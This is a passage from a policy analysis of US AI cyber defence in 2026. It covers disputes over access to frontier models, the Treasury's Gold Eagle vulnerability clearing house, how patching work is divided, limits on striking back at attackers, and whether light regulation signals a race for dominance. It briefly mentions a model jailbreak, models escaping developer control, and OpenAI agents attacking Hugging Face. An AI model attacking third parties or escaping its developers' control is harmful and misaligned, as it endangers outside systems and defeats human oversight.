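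There is little public evidence about how officials have applied the framework. The best-documented interventions, the export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6, came before it was finished. Fortune (2026) reported that five Democratic senators cited both in a letter calling the administration's approach "unpredictable". Since October, Anthropic and the government have jointly vetted users of the least restricted tier of its cyber programme, but that does not show how the NSA decides which models count. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, wrote after the November midterm elections that the way officials had applied the framework showed the danger of arbitrary power. It mentioned the treatment of Anthropic but described no particular review.

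### Who has the better claim to decide

Governments have information that companies lack. Intelligence agencies may know which hospitals or power companies a foreign state is preparing to attack, and could move those targets up the list for access. *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) adds that some defensive work needs data available only to governments, including classified intelligence, police information and readings from official networks. It also argues that the people who test a model should report its risks and leave democratic government to weigh those risks against the model's benefits.

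Accountability is the other main argument for government. Patients can vote against a government that mistakenly leaves their hospital chain off the list of early users, but they can't vote out Anthropic's directors for the same mistake. The hospital chain may also be able to challenge an unlawful government decision in court.

The companies' best argument is that they can act faster than the government. Anthropic's partners were searching for flaws in April, almost four months before the government finished its framework. The government also made defence harder in June, when its order left everyone, including American defenders, without Mythos 5 for two weeks. However, a company can act quickly partly because it does not have to explain its choices or hear appeals from those it leaves out. Its owners may also prefer to give access to large customers, even if a different choice would give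 more protection.

Voters can hold a government responsible only if they know what it decided. RUSI contrasts the American arrangement with the EU's AI Act, which gives the AI Office published powers to demand information from developers and evaluate their general-purpose models. A government can therefore have access to models without keeping the rules secret. Under the American framework, a hospital denied a model may not know whether the developer or the government refused it.

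Courts have protected Anthropic only in part. In February, after the company refused to allow certain uses of its technology in autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the president told federal agencies to stop using the technology and the defence secretary declared the company a supply-chain risk. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that one court permanently blocked a key designation on constitutional and procedural grounds, but an appeals court upheld another. A developer whose main product is off the market may settle with officials rather than wait months for a judgment, even when it thinks it would win.

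RUSI's commentary also warns that companies negotiating with Washington one at a time have little power to resist. Trusted suppliers can win valuable government contracts, while companies that refuse may face consequences. Emil Michael, vice chair of a White House task force on AI, has said the government would probably use export controls again against a company that did not "cooperate", according to the Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (October 2026). Cato fears that a future administration could use the same powers against a developer whose models it considered "too woke" or accused of spreading misinformation.

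Cato wants Congress to set a clear threshold for catastrophic risk and make the government prove its case to a judge before shutting down a model. It admits that this would slow the response to a real emergency, and suggests a faster court procedure when danger is imminent. Whether that is enough depends on how quickly a model could do serious damage. A judge can hear an urgent request within hours, which would have been fast enough in June if the jailbreak was as minor as Anthropic claimed, but could be too late during an attack that spreads in minutes.

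A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October takes a similar approach. A federal judge in Washington, DC, could suspend a model at the Commerce Department's request if it posed an imminent threat of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The threat would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control. No other official could suspend a model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

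By Anthropic's account, the June jailbreak would have fallen far short of this threshold. But a model that made thousands of small attacks on clinics cheaper might also fall short, because each attack would cause limited harm. The threshold is high, and the company that wrote it would have to obey the law. The bill also deals with stopping a model, which is only part of the problem. A judge can decide whether the government has proved a danger, but is badly placed to decide whether a water company should get access before a bank. For that, applicants need published criteria and someone to appeal to.

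*Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that governments have often cited security to justify keeping data inside their borders, regulating online platforms and supervising networks more closely, and that they frequently exaggerated the danger. AI has now made the danger real, which makes their demands for control harder to resist. But a real threat does not prove that central control is the right response, especially when attacks cross borders and no government can stop them alone.

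The June episode partly supports this warning, since a disputed report about one model led to an agreement covering future ones, but the controls lasted less than three weeks. There is good evidence that security can be used to justify hasty and secret decisions, but it is too early to say whether control will keep expanding.

### Countries without a frontier developer

When the US Commerce Department cut off access to Fable, a hospital in Lyon would have lost it as completely as one in Chicago. The Chicago hospital could at least complain to its representative in Congress. France could ask Washington to reconsider, but it had no vote on the decision. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit a few days later, but RUSI found that the meeting produced nothing conclusive.

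US allies cannot rely on friendly relations to get access to the strongest models. In late June, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, a US-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. At the same time, Washington was restricting their access to frontier models, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026). The August briefings did not settle whether a foreign government could be a trusted partner.

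Chatham House describes two choices for such countries. The first is to align with the United States or China, offering data, energy or favourable treatment in return for access. This may bring benefits, since the next big advance in cyber capability will probably come from one of those two countries, but it does not guarantee access to the newest models in a crisis. The second is to coordinate with countries in a similar position by sharing threat information, forming joint response teams and bargaining with AI companies as a group. A large group has some influence because the companies want foreign customers to trust them.

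Some countries are trying to depend less on American companies. A group of British firms plans to build a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, the open-weight model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. No foreign government can switch off a copy of Qwen that Singapore already holds. But attackers can download the same model, so it doesn't give Singapore a head start over them.

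Leaving other countries out can also weaken American defence. In 2017 a self-spreading program disrupted hospitals across England and infected more than 200,000 computer systems worldwide. Komaitis argues that countries without defensive AI will become easier targets from which attacks can spread. Giving an ally access therefore protects some Americans too, although each new recipient increases the risk of a leak.

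In December 2024, Zelikow and colleagues proposed a way to share part of this work. A small coalition of countries that were "ready, willing, and able" would assess how hostile states and dangerous people might use the most advanced models, including models unlike any that Western companies sell. It would also assess the danger of losing control of a highly capable model. The coalition would then use these assessments to develop countermeasures and prepare for attacks. Larger circles would include the companies and countries that supply AI technology, and the wider network of national AI safety institutes. Zelikow and colleagues argue that companies "should not grade their own homework", so they want governments to be able to test models themselves.

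Parts of such a coalition already exist. The American and British institutes were testing models together before release in 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3. Joint testing would let an ally check an American claim that a jailbreak was dangerous, instead of trusting either Washington or the developer. But joint testing alone would not give the ally's hospitals access to the model, and countries outside the coalition would still depend on what its members chose to share. It would also require the United States to treat its allies as partners in assessing threats, but in June 2026 Washington cut off their citizens without publishing its reasons.

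## How governments and companies can divide the work

Suppose a researcher with a powerful AI model finds a flaw in the 20-year-old controller that runs the pumps and chlorine dosing at a small town's waterworks. Another 400 utilities use the same type of controller. Anyone who can reach it over a network could change how much chlorine goes into the water. The researcher understands the flaw but has no access to the waterworks. The manufacturer can write a patch but can't make the utility install it. The utility can install the patch, but its only technician has never seen the controller's code.

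### From discovery to a working repair

Finding software flaws is no longer the hard part. The public catalogue of known flaws had grown by more than 67,000 entries in 2026 by mid-September, according to ITPro's *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (2026). That already exceeded a mid-year forecast of about 66,000 for the whole year, cited in GitLab's *What CISA’s new cyber strategy means for how you ship software* (2026). AI developers and large software companies have the knowledge and money to find these flaws.

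Somebody then has to confirm that the flaw is real. CISA has legal authority to receive reports about critical infrastructure, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*. Open Charge Alliance's *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (2026) describes how CISA handles these reports with help from Idaho National Laboratory, a federal research laboratory. An analyst checks that the flaw is new, opens a case and puts the researcher in touch with the manufacturer, which is asked to confirm the claim. If necessary, a laboratory tests what the flaw could do. The government pays for the analyst, but the manufacturer has the code, so the repair may stop here if the manufacturer has gone out of business or ignores the message.

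The next step is to rank the flaws, because no utility can fix them all. Jay Gazlay, a CISA official responsible for managing software flaws, said in October that "most vulnerabilities can be safely ignored", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. Microsoft's figures support this. The company had passed 4,000 catalogued flaws for the year by October, while CISA had added only 26 Microsoft flaws, roughly one for every 150, to its list of those that attackers use, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026).

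Deciding which flaws to fix first takes information from both governments and companies. The government may know that a foreign state is probing waterworks, but only the utility knows whether its controller is connected to the internet. Gazlay therefore wants organisations to keep a full list of their equipment and software. A flaw ranked low can also become more serious later. Gazlay's team used a frontier model to turn a fairly minor flaw, which could only disrupt a service, into one that let an attacker run code.

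The manufacturer is best placed to write the patch. It has a commercial reason to patch a current product, but for a 20-year-old controller it may prefer to sell a replacement. Until the patch is ready, everyone who knows about the flaw has to keep quiet, and the usual rules on who may be told are not legally binding. In October 2026, details of a PHP flaw leaked a day early, as the following week's edition of Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports. The internet company Akamai says a researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and that attempts to exploit the flaw began before most administrators knew about it.

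The patch then needs testing on old equipment, which is hardest for a small utility because its only controller is running the town's water. If each of the 400 utilities spent $10,000 on a spare controller and an engineer, the total would be $4 million. A national laboratory with the same controller might do most of the testing once for $200,000. Each utility would still have to check its own settings, but it would know that the patch works on that type of controller.

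Only the utility can decide when to stop the pumps and install the patch. Even organisations with more staff are slow to patch. According to a Verizon report cited by GitLab, organisations took a median of 43 days to fully patch flaws that attackers were already using, up from 32 a year earlier, and had completely fixed only 26% of them. In the EU, 45% of surveyed IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026).

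Australia's cyber security agency has seen most exploitation happen within two weeks of a patch or warning, and some within 48 hours, according to iTnews' *Silverstripe patches critical flaws that let attackers take over CMS sites*. A utility that took 43 days to install a patch would be exposed for about four weeks after those first two. If it can't install the patch sooner, it can disconnect the controller from the internet, separate it from the office network and watch for unusual commands. These steps cost less than a new controller, but someone has to know how to do them.

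The utility must also be ready to recover if the attack succeeds. In a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, every industrial security chief who answered expected their plant to keep running if an attacker took over its office computers, though about 62% expected to rely on manual controls for a time. Help Net Security reports that their engineers were less confident. A waterworks can test whether manual control would work by running its pumps by hand for a day.

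The repair is therefore most likely to fail during testing and installation, late in the process. The utility has full authority over those steps but the least money, and the companies with the best models have no authority over them. A good division of work would put more money and expertise into those steps while leaving control of the pumps with the people who understand them.

### The Treasury clearing house

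Executive Order 14409 gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearing house for software flaws, with AI companies and infrastructure operators taking part voluntarily. The administration launched it as Gold Eagle on 14 July 2026, 12 days late, and said it was already operating, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. The Treasury runs it with CISA and the Pentagon. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not order companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

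Reports arrive through VINCE, an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Software removes duplicates and picks out the reports that matter most. Analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center can then arrange for the manufacturers to release a fix before the details become public.

Gold Eagle seems to be working, but outsiders cannot tell how well. At its launch, the White House said it had begun collecting reports from several industries and helping to distribute patches, according to Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026). More than three months later, Gazlay said the platform was still preparing to handle hundreds of thousands of cases. Neither statement included a count of repaired flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, urged the government in August to record a baseline,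 warning that otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped".

Moussouris also thinks the CERT Coordination Center has too few analysts (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). Suppose 200,000 reports arrive in a year, software correctly sets aside 95% of them, and each analyst can see 200 cases a year through to a patch. The remaining 10,000 reports would need 50 analysts. If the software set aside only 90%, 20,000 reports would remain and need 100 analysts, so a small change in how well the software sorts reports can double the staff needed.

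Critics also question the choice of the Treasury. The department has some claim to lead because large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. But Moussouris points out that manufacturers and researchers have worked for years with CISA and the CERT Coordination Center, but not with the Treasury. She also warns that a single store of unpatched flaws would be a "juicy target". *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026) mentions a recent breach of a Treasury system, which makes her warning more pressing. The breach does not show that VINCE is unsafe, because Carnegie Mellon runs it, not the Treasury.

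Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the clearing house. Companies have set up their own hubs, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from the security firm Chainguard. Stamos also wants the government to restaff CISA, which Congress gave this job. This is a good argument against a new lead agency but a weak one against public coordination, because a private hub could tell the waterworks about the flaw in its controller without knowing that a foreign state was looking for it. Even Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, thinks the government has an important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it.

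Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, objects that a purely voluntary scheme will put banks and national security at risk. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, replied that the order "strikes a very good balance between innovation and safety", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026). Warner's objection matters most when a manufacturer ignores a confirmed flaw, because Gold Eagle can then do little more than warn the manufacturer's customers. Compulsion would be less useful for getting companies to share early findings, since a company that fears punishment has a reason not to look for flaws.

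Legal protection may do more to encourage sharing. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits and regulatory penalties when they share information about threats and defences, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026). The act is due to expire in December 2026, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. At its November meeting, the task force discussed ways for infrastructure operators to report flaws and attacks without fear of legal consequences. If the act lapses, a cautious lawyer could advise the waterworks not to share any information with Gold Eagle.

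### A research centre, grants and purchasing rules

In July 2026 CSIS proposed a new federally funded research and development centre, an independent organisation that works for the government over many years. CISA would design a national system for tracking breaches, and the centre would take over routine data collection. It would apply the same definitions to every breach, remove victims' names and publish trends every quarter. It could also coordinate researchers and patches. CSIS suggests existing national laboratories could apply to host it.

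Such a centre would help to solve the problem Dykstra and Yurcik describe, that nobody knows how many breaches happen. A company might also speak more freely to an organisation that cannot fine it. But the Software Engineering Institute is already a federally funded research centre, and Moussouris considers its CERT Coordination Center short of analysts. A new centre with too little money would have the same shortage, and it would take time to build while attackers were already using AI. More analysts at the existing centre would probably help the waterworks sooner. The CSIS proposal is better suited to collecting evidence over many years.

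Neither the clearing house nor the research centre pays for installation. CSIS wants Congress to help with the cost, and thinks utilities will need "high-end technical expertise, funding, and pressure". The June order is less helpful because it told the White House budget office to look for grant money for applicants developing advanced AI detection of flaws (Federal Register). That would fund more work on finding flaws, the step that is already far ahead of the others.

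Suppose instead that the government spent $100,000 a year on each technician, and each technician served five small utilities. Covering 1,000 utilities would take 200 technicians and cost $20 million a year, less than 1% of the White House's latest request for CISA. But the United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Covering 40,000 would cost $800 million a year, about a third of that request, and the country might not have 8,000 suitable people to hire. A sensible programme would start with the utilities whose failure would harm the most people. It could also make the money conditional on an equipment list and a tested backup.

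States may be better placed to run such a programme because they are closer to the utilities. In August, California announced an AI Cyber Defense Program to help find flaws, strengthen networks and respond to attacks across state systems and critical infrastructure. CISA's four-year strategy of 26 October concentrates on operational technology, the equipment that runs machinery such as pumps. CISA has until late April 2027 to publish a plan for carrying it out.

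Open-source maintainers need a different kind of help, because most of their users pay them nothing. CSIS suggests that a non-profit could pool public and private money for them while they stay independent. The money would help most if it paid people to check reports and prepare fixes, since maintainers already receive more reports than they can handle.

Purchasing rules would need much less public money. CSIS wants federal agencies and the companies in Project Glasswing to agree on minimum security requirements, which six months later would apply to all software that the government and its contractors buy. A manufacturer that improved a product to keep its federal customers would probably sell the improved version to hospitals and utilities too. But some of the companies helping to write the requirements would also be selling software to the government, so an agency with its own experts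 should have the final say. The rules would also do little for a controller that a town bought 20 years ago and does not plan to replace.

### What three earlier programmes suggest

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 and offered $29.5 million in prizes. Teams built systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source software without human help. In the final, the seven systems found 54 (86%) of the flaws the organisers had planted and patched 43 of them. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. The average cost was about $152 per task. Trail of Bits, which later joined OpenAI in Patch the Planet, came second.

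Prizes worked well because DARPA could define success in advance and check each patch automatically. The teams also made their systems freely available to the public. A waterworks is harder to patch, because its controller may run code that outsiders can't inspect and a bad patch could stop real pumps. DARPA and its health counterpart, ARPA-H, offered a further $1.4 million, about 5% of the main prize money, for using the tools in infrastructure software. A follow-up that helped utilities would have to spend far more on getting the tools into use.

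The second precedent is closer to Gold Eagle. In 1998 a presidential directive encouraged private companies to set up centres for sharing information about threats. Banks opened the first in 1999, and water utilities started theirs in 2002. Membership fees fund most of these centres, so they cost taxpayers little. The banks' centre now has thousands of members around the world, but by the early 2020s the water centre had only a few hundred of the country's 50,000 water systems as members. A separate centre for state and local governments relied on federal money, lost it in 2025 and began charging its members.

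Nobody knows how many attacks these centres prevented, but their membership suggests that voluntary sharing suits rich companies with security teams better than small utilities. The same could be true of Gold Eagle, especially under a department that knows banks best. Gold Eagle is also riskier than the older centres, which mainly share warnings about attacks, because a leak from a store of unpatched flaws would give attackers new ways in. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked information sharing second among priorities for AI security by importance but sixth by cost-effectiveness. They ranked incident response plans third by cost-effectiveness, which suggests that shared warnings are more useful to organisations that already have such plans.

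Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to develop COVID-19 vaccines, shows what a large public buyer can do. The government committed roughly $18 billion in 2020. It promised Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses, payable only if regulators authorised the vaccine. Pfizer bore the risk that the vaccine would fail, but had a guaranteed buyer if it was authorised. Regulators authorised two vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the programme began.

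The government could make a similar promise to manufacturers of control equipment. Suppose it offered to buy 10,000 replacement controllers at $5,000 each if they passed a national laboratory's security tests. It would spend $50 million if a manufacturer succeeded and nothing on controllers if none did. The comparison with vaccines is limited because one vaccine works in almost everyone, while waterworks use many kinds of equipment, and an attacker can look for new flaws in the replacement as soon as it goes on sale.

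Warp Speed also had trouble getting people vaccinated. Officials had hoped to vaccinate 20 million people by the end of 2020, but fewer than 3 million had received a first dose by then. States and hospitals had to give the injections, and many had received little money or notice. A programme that buys patches or controllers without paying people to install them would probably fail in the same way.

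### Where private action should stop

A company may disconnect an attacker from its own network without asking anybody. Striking back means entering the attacker's computers, perhaps to identify the attacker, delete stolen files or stop the attack. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act generally makes it a crime to enter a computer without authorisation, even for the victim of an attack. The June order told the attorney general to prioritise prosecutions of people who use AI to break into computers, and it makes no exception for companies responding to an attack.

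In 2017 Representative Tom Graves introduced a bill that would have let victims enter an attacker's computers for limited purposes after notifying the FBI, but Congress never passed it. Supporters of such laws argue that police rarely catch foreign hackers and that the victim sees the attack first. They also hope that attackers will give up if attacks become riskier, which fits Varian's model of a contest between attacker and defender.

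The main objection is that companies will hit the wrong target. Attackers often work through other people's computers, such as those of a clinic with weak security. Suppose a company's defensive AI disables 40 machines it has identified as hostile, and each identification has a 95% chance of being correct. On average, two of the machines will belong to innocent people, and if the errors are independent, the chance of no mistakes is only about 13%. A foreign government might also treat an American company's attack as an act of the United States and retaliate against someone other than the company.

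Deterrence is also less convincing against AI-enabled attacks. A criminal who loses a rented server can copy the same AI agent to another, perhaps within minutes. Arresting the criminal or seizing the money would do more lasting damage, and both require government authority.

According to *Fighting AI with AI* (Baldoni, 2026), a White House memorandum of August 2026 lets vetted US companies carry out specified cyber-surveillance against foreign criminal organisations, with written government approval for each operation. This middle course gives the government access to private skills without letting companies choose their own targets. Approval could be too slow during an attack that lasts minutes, but surveillance of a criminal group usually takes much longer.

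For faster emergencies, Baldoni proposes that governments decide in advance what companies may do on systems they control. A cloud provider could suspend an AI agent, cut off its access or isolate a machine, because it can reverse these steps if it has made a mistake. Any action on an adversary's systems or in a third country's infrastructure would need government authorisation. Under such a rule, OpenAI could have shut down its own agents as soon as it learned they were attacking Hugging Face, but it could not have entered a third company's computers to stop them.

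This limit is sensible because it depends on who controls the computer, and a company can usually find that out faster than it can identify an attacker. Baldoni also cites Microsoft's help to Ukraine in 2022, when the company detected destructive software hours before the Russian invasion, warned the Ukrainian government and sent new protections to its customers. Microsoft did this with its own products, so a company can contribute a great deal to national defence without striking back.

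### Who should lead each task

The leader should normally be whoever already has the knowledge and authority for a task, with public money where that party cannot pay.

| Task | Natural leader | When that changes |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | AI developers and software makers | The government pays for the search if a product matters to the public but has few paying customers |
| Confirming and ranking flaws | CISA, with the manufacturer | Industry hubs lead if CISA and its partners cannot answer urgent reports within days |
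| Writing the patch | The manufacturer or maintainer | The government pays someone else if the manufacturer has closed or abandoned the product |
| Testing on old equipment | A national laboratory | The utility leads, with public help, if its equipment is unique |
| Installing the patch | The utility | A regulator sets a deadline if delay endangers other people |
| Watching for attacks | The utility or its contractor | Government agencies lead if a foreign state is attacking many utilities |
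| Recovering | The utility | State or federal authorities lead if a whole region loses service |
| Acting against the attacker | The government | A vetted company acts if it has written approval for that operation |

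## How light regulation comes to be read as a race for dominance

The United States relies mostly on voluntary cooperation for AI defence and has put few binding rules on the companies that build frontier models. Other governments can see this restraint but not the reason for it. Some observers conclude from the restraint that the United States is in a race for dominance, a contest in which each side wants a decisive lead and counts a rival's gain as its own loss. Whether they are right depends on what else could explain the restraint and on the government's other statements and actions.

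### Four motives for the same policy

A government may impose few rules because it believes innovation does more good than regulation would, because it does not yet know what to regulate, because it is listening to companies that don't want to be regulated, or because it wants to dominate. It may have several of these reasons at once, and any of them can lead to the same lack of law.

A government's other policies help show why it regulates AI lightly. A government that believes in innovation would probably cut rules in other industries too, and would be pleased if other countries copied it. One that was unsure would pay for testing and write rules as the evidence came in. One swayed by industry would tend to favour the companies in its other policies as well. One seeking dominance would leave its own companies free while keeping chips and models away from its rivals.

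Governments with different concerns about AI can make the same policy choice, so the choice alone does not reveal those concerns. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain did not. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. US Vice President JD Vance, by contrast, used his speech at the summit to attack excessive regulation.

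### How far restraint should change a belief

A calculation can show how much an observer should learn from restraint. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a state is racing for dominance. A racing state would hold back from regulation with probability 90%, and a state that is not racing would do so with probability 60%. The state then holds back. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is racing becomes

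(0.30 × 0.90) / (0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.60) = 0.27 / 0.69, or about 39%.

The belief rises by only nine points because restraint is common among states that are not racing.

Suppose the state's leaders also talk of dominance. A racing state would use such language with probability 90% and any other state with probability 30%. If language and restraint are independent once the motive is known, the chance becomes

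(0.27 × 0.90) / (0.27 × 0.90 + 0.42 × 0.30) = 0.243 / 0.369, or about 66%.

The language changes the observer's mind more than the regulatory restraint does, because a racing state is three times as likely as any other state to use that language but only one and a half times as likely to show restraint.

Observers who start with different suspicions will still disagree after seeing the same evidence.

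| Belief at the start | After restraint | After restraint and dominance language |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 33% |
| 30% | 39% | 66% |
| 60% | 69% | 87% |

An ally might start near the top of the table and a rival near the bottom, so they could reach very different conclusions even if both reason well.

An observer may also respond as if the state were racing without believing that it probably is. Suppose that ignoring a real race would do three times as much harm as responding to an imaginary one. It then makes sense to respond whenever the chance of a race is above 25%. In the example, the observer already put the chance above 25% before anyone mentioned dominance. If the two mistakes were equally harmful, the threshold would be 50%, and the observer would respond only after someone mentioned dominance.

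### The security dilemma

The result can be a security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis described in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The steps one state takes to feel safer make others feel less safe, so they respond in kind. This can happen even when neither side wants a conflict and both only fear falling behind, because each sees the other's precautions as a threat.

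In AI, the sequence might begin when one government drops a planned safety review because it fears that a rival will catch up. The rival sees this as a bid for dominance and gives its own developers more money and fewer obligations. The first government then treats this reaction as proof that it was right to drop the review.

Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and states cannot tell each other's defensive preparations from offensive ones. It is least severe when defending is easier and states can tell the preparations apart, because a state can then protect itself without alarming others.

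Cyber defence does badly on the second condition, because a model that finds flaws so that a hospital can patch them can find the same flaws for an intruder. A foreign intelligence service that learned of Project Glasswing could not be sure that every flaw was reported to the people who repair it. The first condition is harder to judge. Patching a flaw removes the attacker's opening, but many organisations take weeks to install a patch. Faster patching would also ease the security dilemma, since a country with well-maintained systems has less to fear from a rival's models.

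The theory fits AI regulation less well than it fits weapons. A missile threatens its target directly, while light regulation threatens another country only if it helps developers build stronger models sooner. Whether lighter rules preserve a lead is disputed. Many steps that make a country safer from AI, such as keeping backups or screening DNA orders, do not threaten anyone.

### What the US government has written

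US officials have openly connected deregulation with dominance. In January 2025 President Trump signed the order *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order required officials to review everything agencies had done under President Biden's 2023 AI order, and to suspend, revise or rescind any action that might stand in the way of the new policy, or propose doing so.

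The same sentence of the order lists three purposes for that dominance: human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. A government could pursue all three without treating every foreign success as a loss. But "dominance" is stronger than "leadership", the word in the order's title, because several countries can lead in different parts of a field but cannot all dominate it.

In his Paris speech the following month, Vance gave a wider range of reasons. According to Roll Call's transcript, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he called the United States the leader in AI and said "our administration plans to keep it that way". He also argued that restricting AI would unfairly help established companies and paralyse a promising technology, and he wanted AI to stay free of ideological bias and create jobs. The Washington Times (2025) quoted him as saying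 the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

In the speech, Vance invited other countries to adopt the American model if it suited them, which fits badly with a wish to leave them behind. If he believed that light rules gave the United States an advantage, he was inviting others to copy it. However, he also warned foreign governments against tightening their rules on American technology companies. Lighter rules in Europe would help those companies sell there, so the invitation is consistent with commercial interest as well as with principle.

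Two press reports of the speech show how easily readers read a motive into light regulation. The Daily Herald's *JD Vance rails against ‘excessive regulation’ of AI at Paris summit* described the American approach as hands-off "to fuel innovation" and China as "vying for dominance". The Associated Press's *Vance offers an 'America First' argument on AI deregulation* (2025) said Vance spoke about maintaining US dominance.

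The White House's *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) is much more explicit. Its introduction says the United States is in "a race to achieve global dominance", compares this with the space race, and predicts that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. In a statement at the front, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged" technological dominance. His wording comes close to the definition of a race for dominance, since an unchallenged position leaves no room for a successful rival.

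The plan also contains evidence for the other motives. It warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy "at this early stage", which suggests uncertainty about what rules the technology will need. It includes work on testing models and understanding how they operate, and it says that states may pass "prudent laws" that do not unduly restrict innovation.

The White House's support for open-weight models is harder to classify. Chinese companies can use such models too, so a government that counted every rival's gain as a loss would have reason to discourage them. But the White House argued that open American models could become global standards and therefore had "geostrategic value", so releasing them openly can also be a way to compete for influence.

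Later documents use similar language. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), a November order to build an AI platform for science, again refers to a race for global technology dominance. The White House compares the effort in urgency to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its December order against state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), links American leadership in AI to "dominance across many domains". The June 2026 order on early access to models, as printed in the Federal Register, attributes the country's lead partly to its refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation" and promises a cybersecurity effort that will strengthen "our global AI dominance".

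These texts are not independent, so each one adds little fresh evidence. The January order called for the July plan, and the Department of Commerce's *Artificial Intelligence* page repeats the plan's opening almost word for word. An official who copies an approved sentence reveals little about the government's motive that the first use had not revealed. The rise in the observer's belief from 39% to more than 99% in the earlier example therefore does not apply here, because it assumed five independent uses of dominance language.

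The copies are not always exact either. The government's *AI Action Plan* website says the winner will gain "economic and security benefits", while the plan itself says "economic and military benefits". A foreign defence ministry could find "military" more worrying than "security", though the difference may be only a minor edit to the web page.

The administration also uses the word "dominance" about other industries. In February 2025 Trump created a National Energy Dominance Council, and in June he signed an order called *Unleashing American Drone Dominance*. If this is how the administration talks about industries it likes, its use of the word is weaker evidence about AI. Suppose a state with this habit had a 70% chance, instead of 30%, of using dominance language even if it were not racing. The observer's belief would then rise from 39% to only 45%.

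### The order renaming AI

On 29 September 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The full text of the order, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, for now gives the new term the same meaning that "artificial intelligence" already has in federal law, which covers quite ordinary systems. But researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system that far outperforms people at almost everything, so a foreign reader might take the order as an announcement that the United States was racing to build one, though the text does not support that reading.

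The order places America "at the forefront" of a technological revolution, but it does not mention China, a race or dominance. Trump's own explanation was that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", as he had told the UN General Assembly a week earlier, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times presents the name change as an attempt to improve AI's image among Americans worried about jobs and electricity prices, and cites a poll in which 71% wanted stricter guardrails.

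The White House announced a voluntary accord with AI companies on the same day, and Vance praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). That preference could reflect faith in innovation, closeness to industry or both. The renaming order has a more dramatic title than the July 2025 plan, but it is much weaker evidence of a race.

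### Chip sales as a test of motive

Statements are easy to make, so conduct that would require a racing state to give something up is a better test. Advanced AI chips are among the scarcest things a developer needs, and a government determined to keep a decisive lead over China would be expected to withhold them. The July plan listed stronger enforcement of chip export controls among its aims. The dominance reading predicts this combination of light domestic regulation and strict export controls.

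In December 2025 the administration relaxed its denial of chips to China, agreeing to let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved Chinese customers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had lobbied for months beforehand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers. About a quarter were for Tencent and Alibaba, two of China's largest technology companies, which the Pentagon now classes as Chinese military companies.

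By May, however, no Chinese buyer had received any of these chips, and Nvidia later said it had stopped sending H200s to China. The approvals are therefore better evidence of American intentions than of Chinese computing power. They are hard to explain if Washington treats any Chinese gain as its own loss. Industry influence is a plausible explanation, given the lobbying. Trump also announced that the government would take 25% of the revenue, which adds a financial motive.

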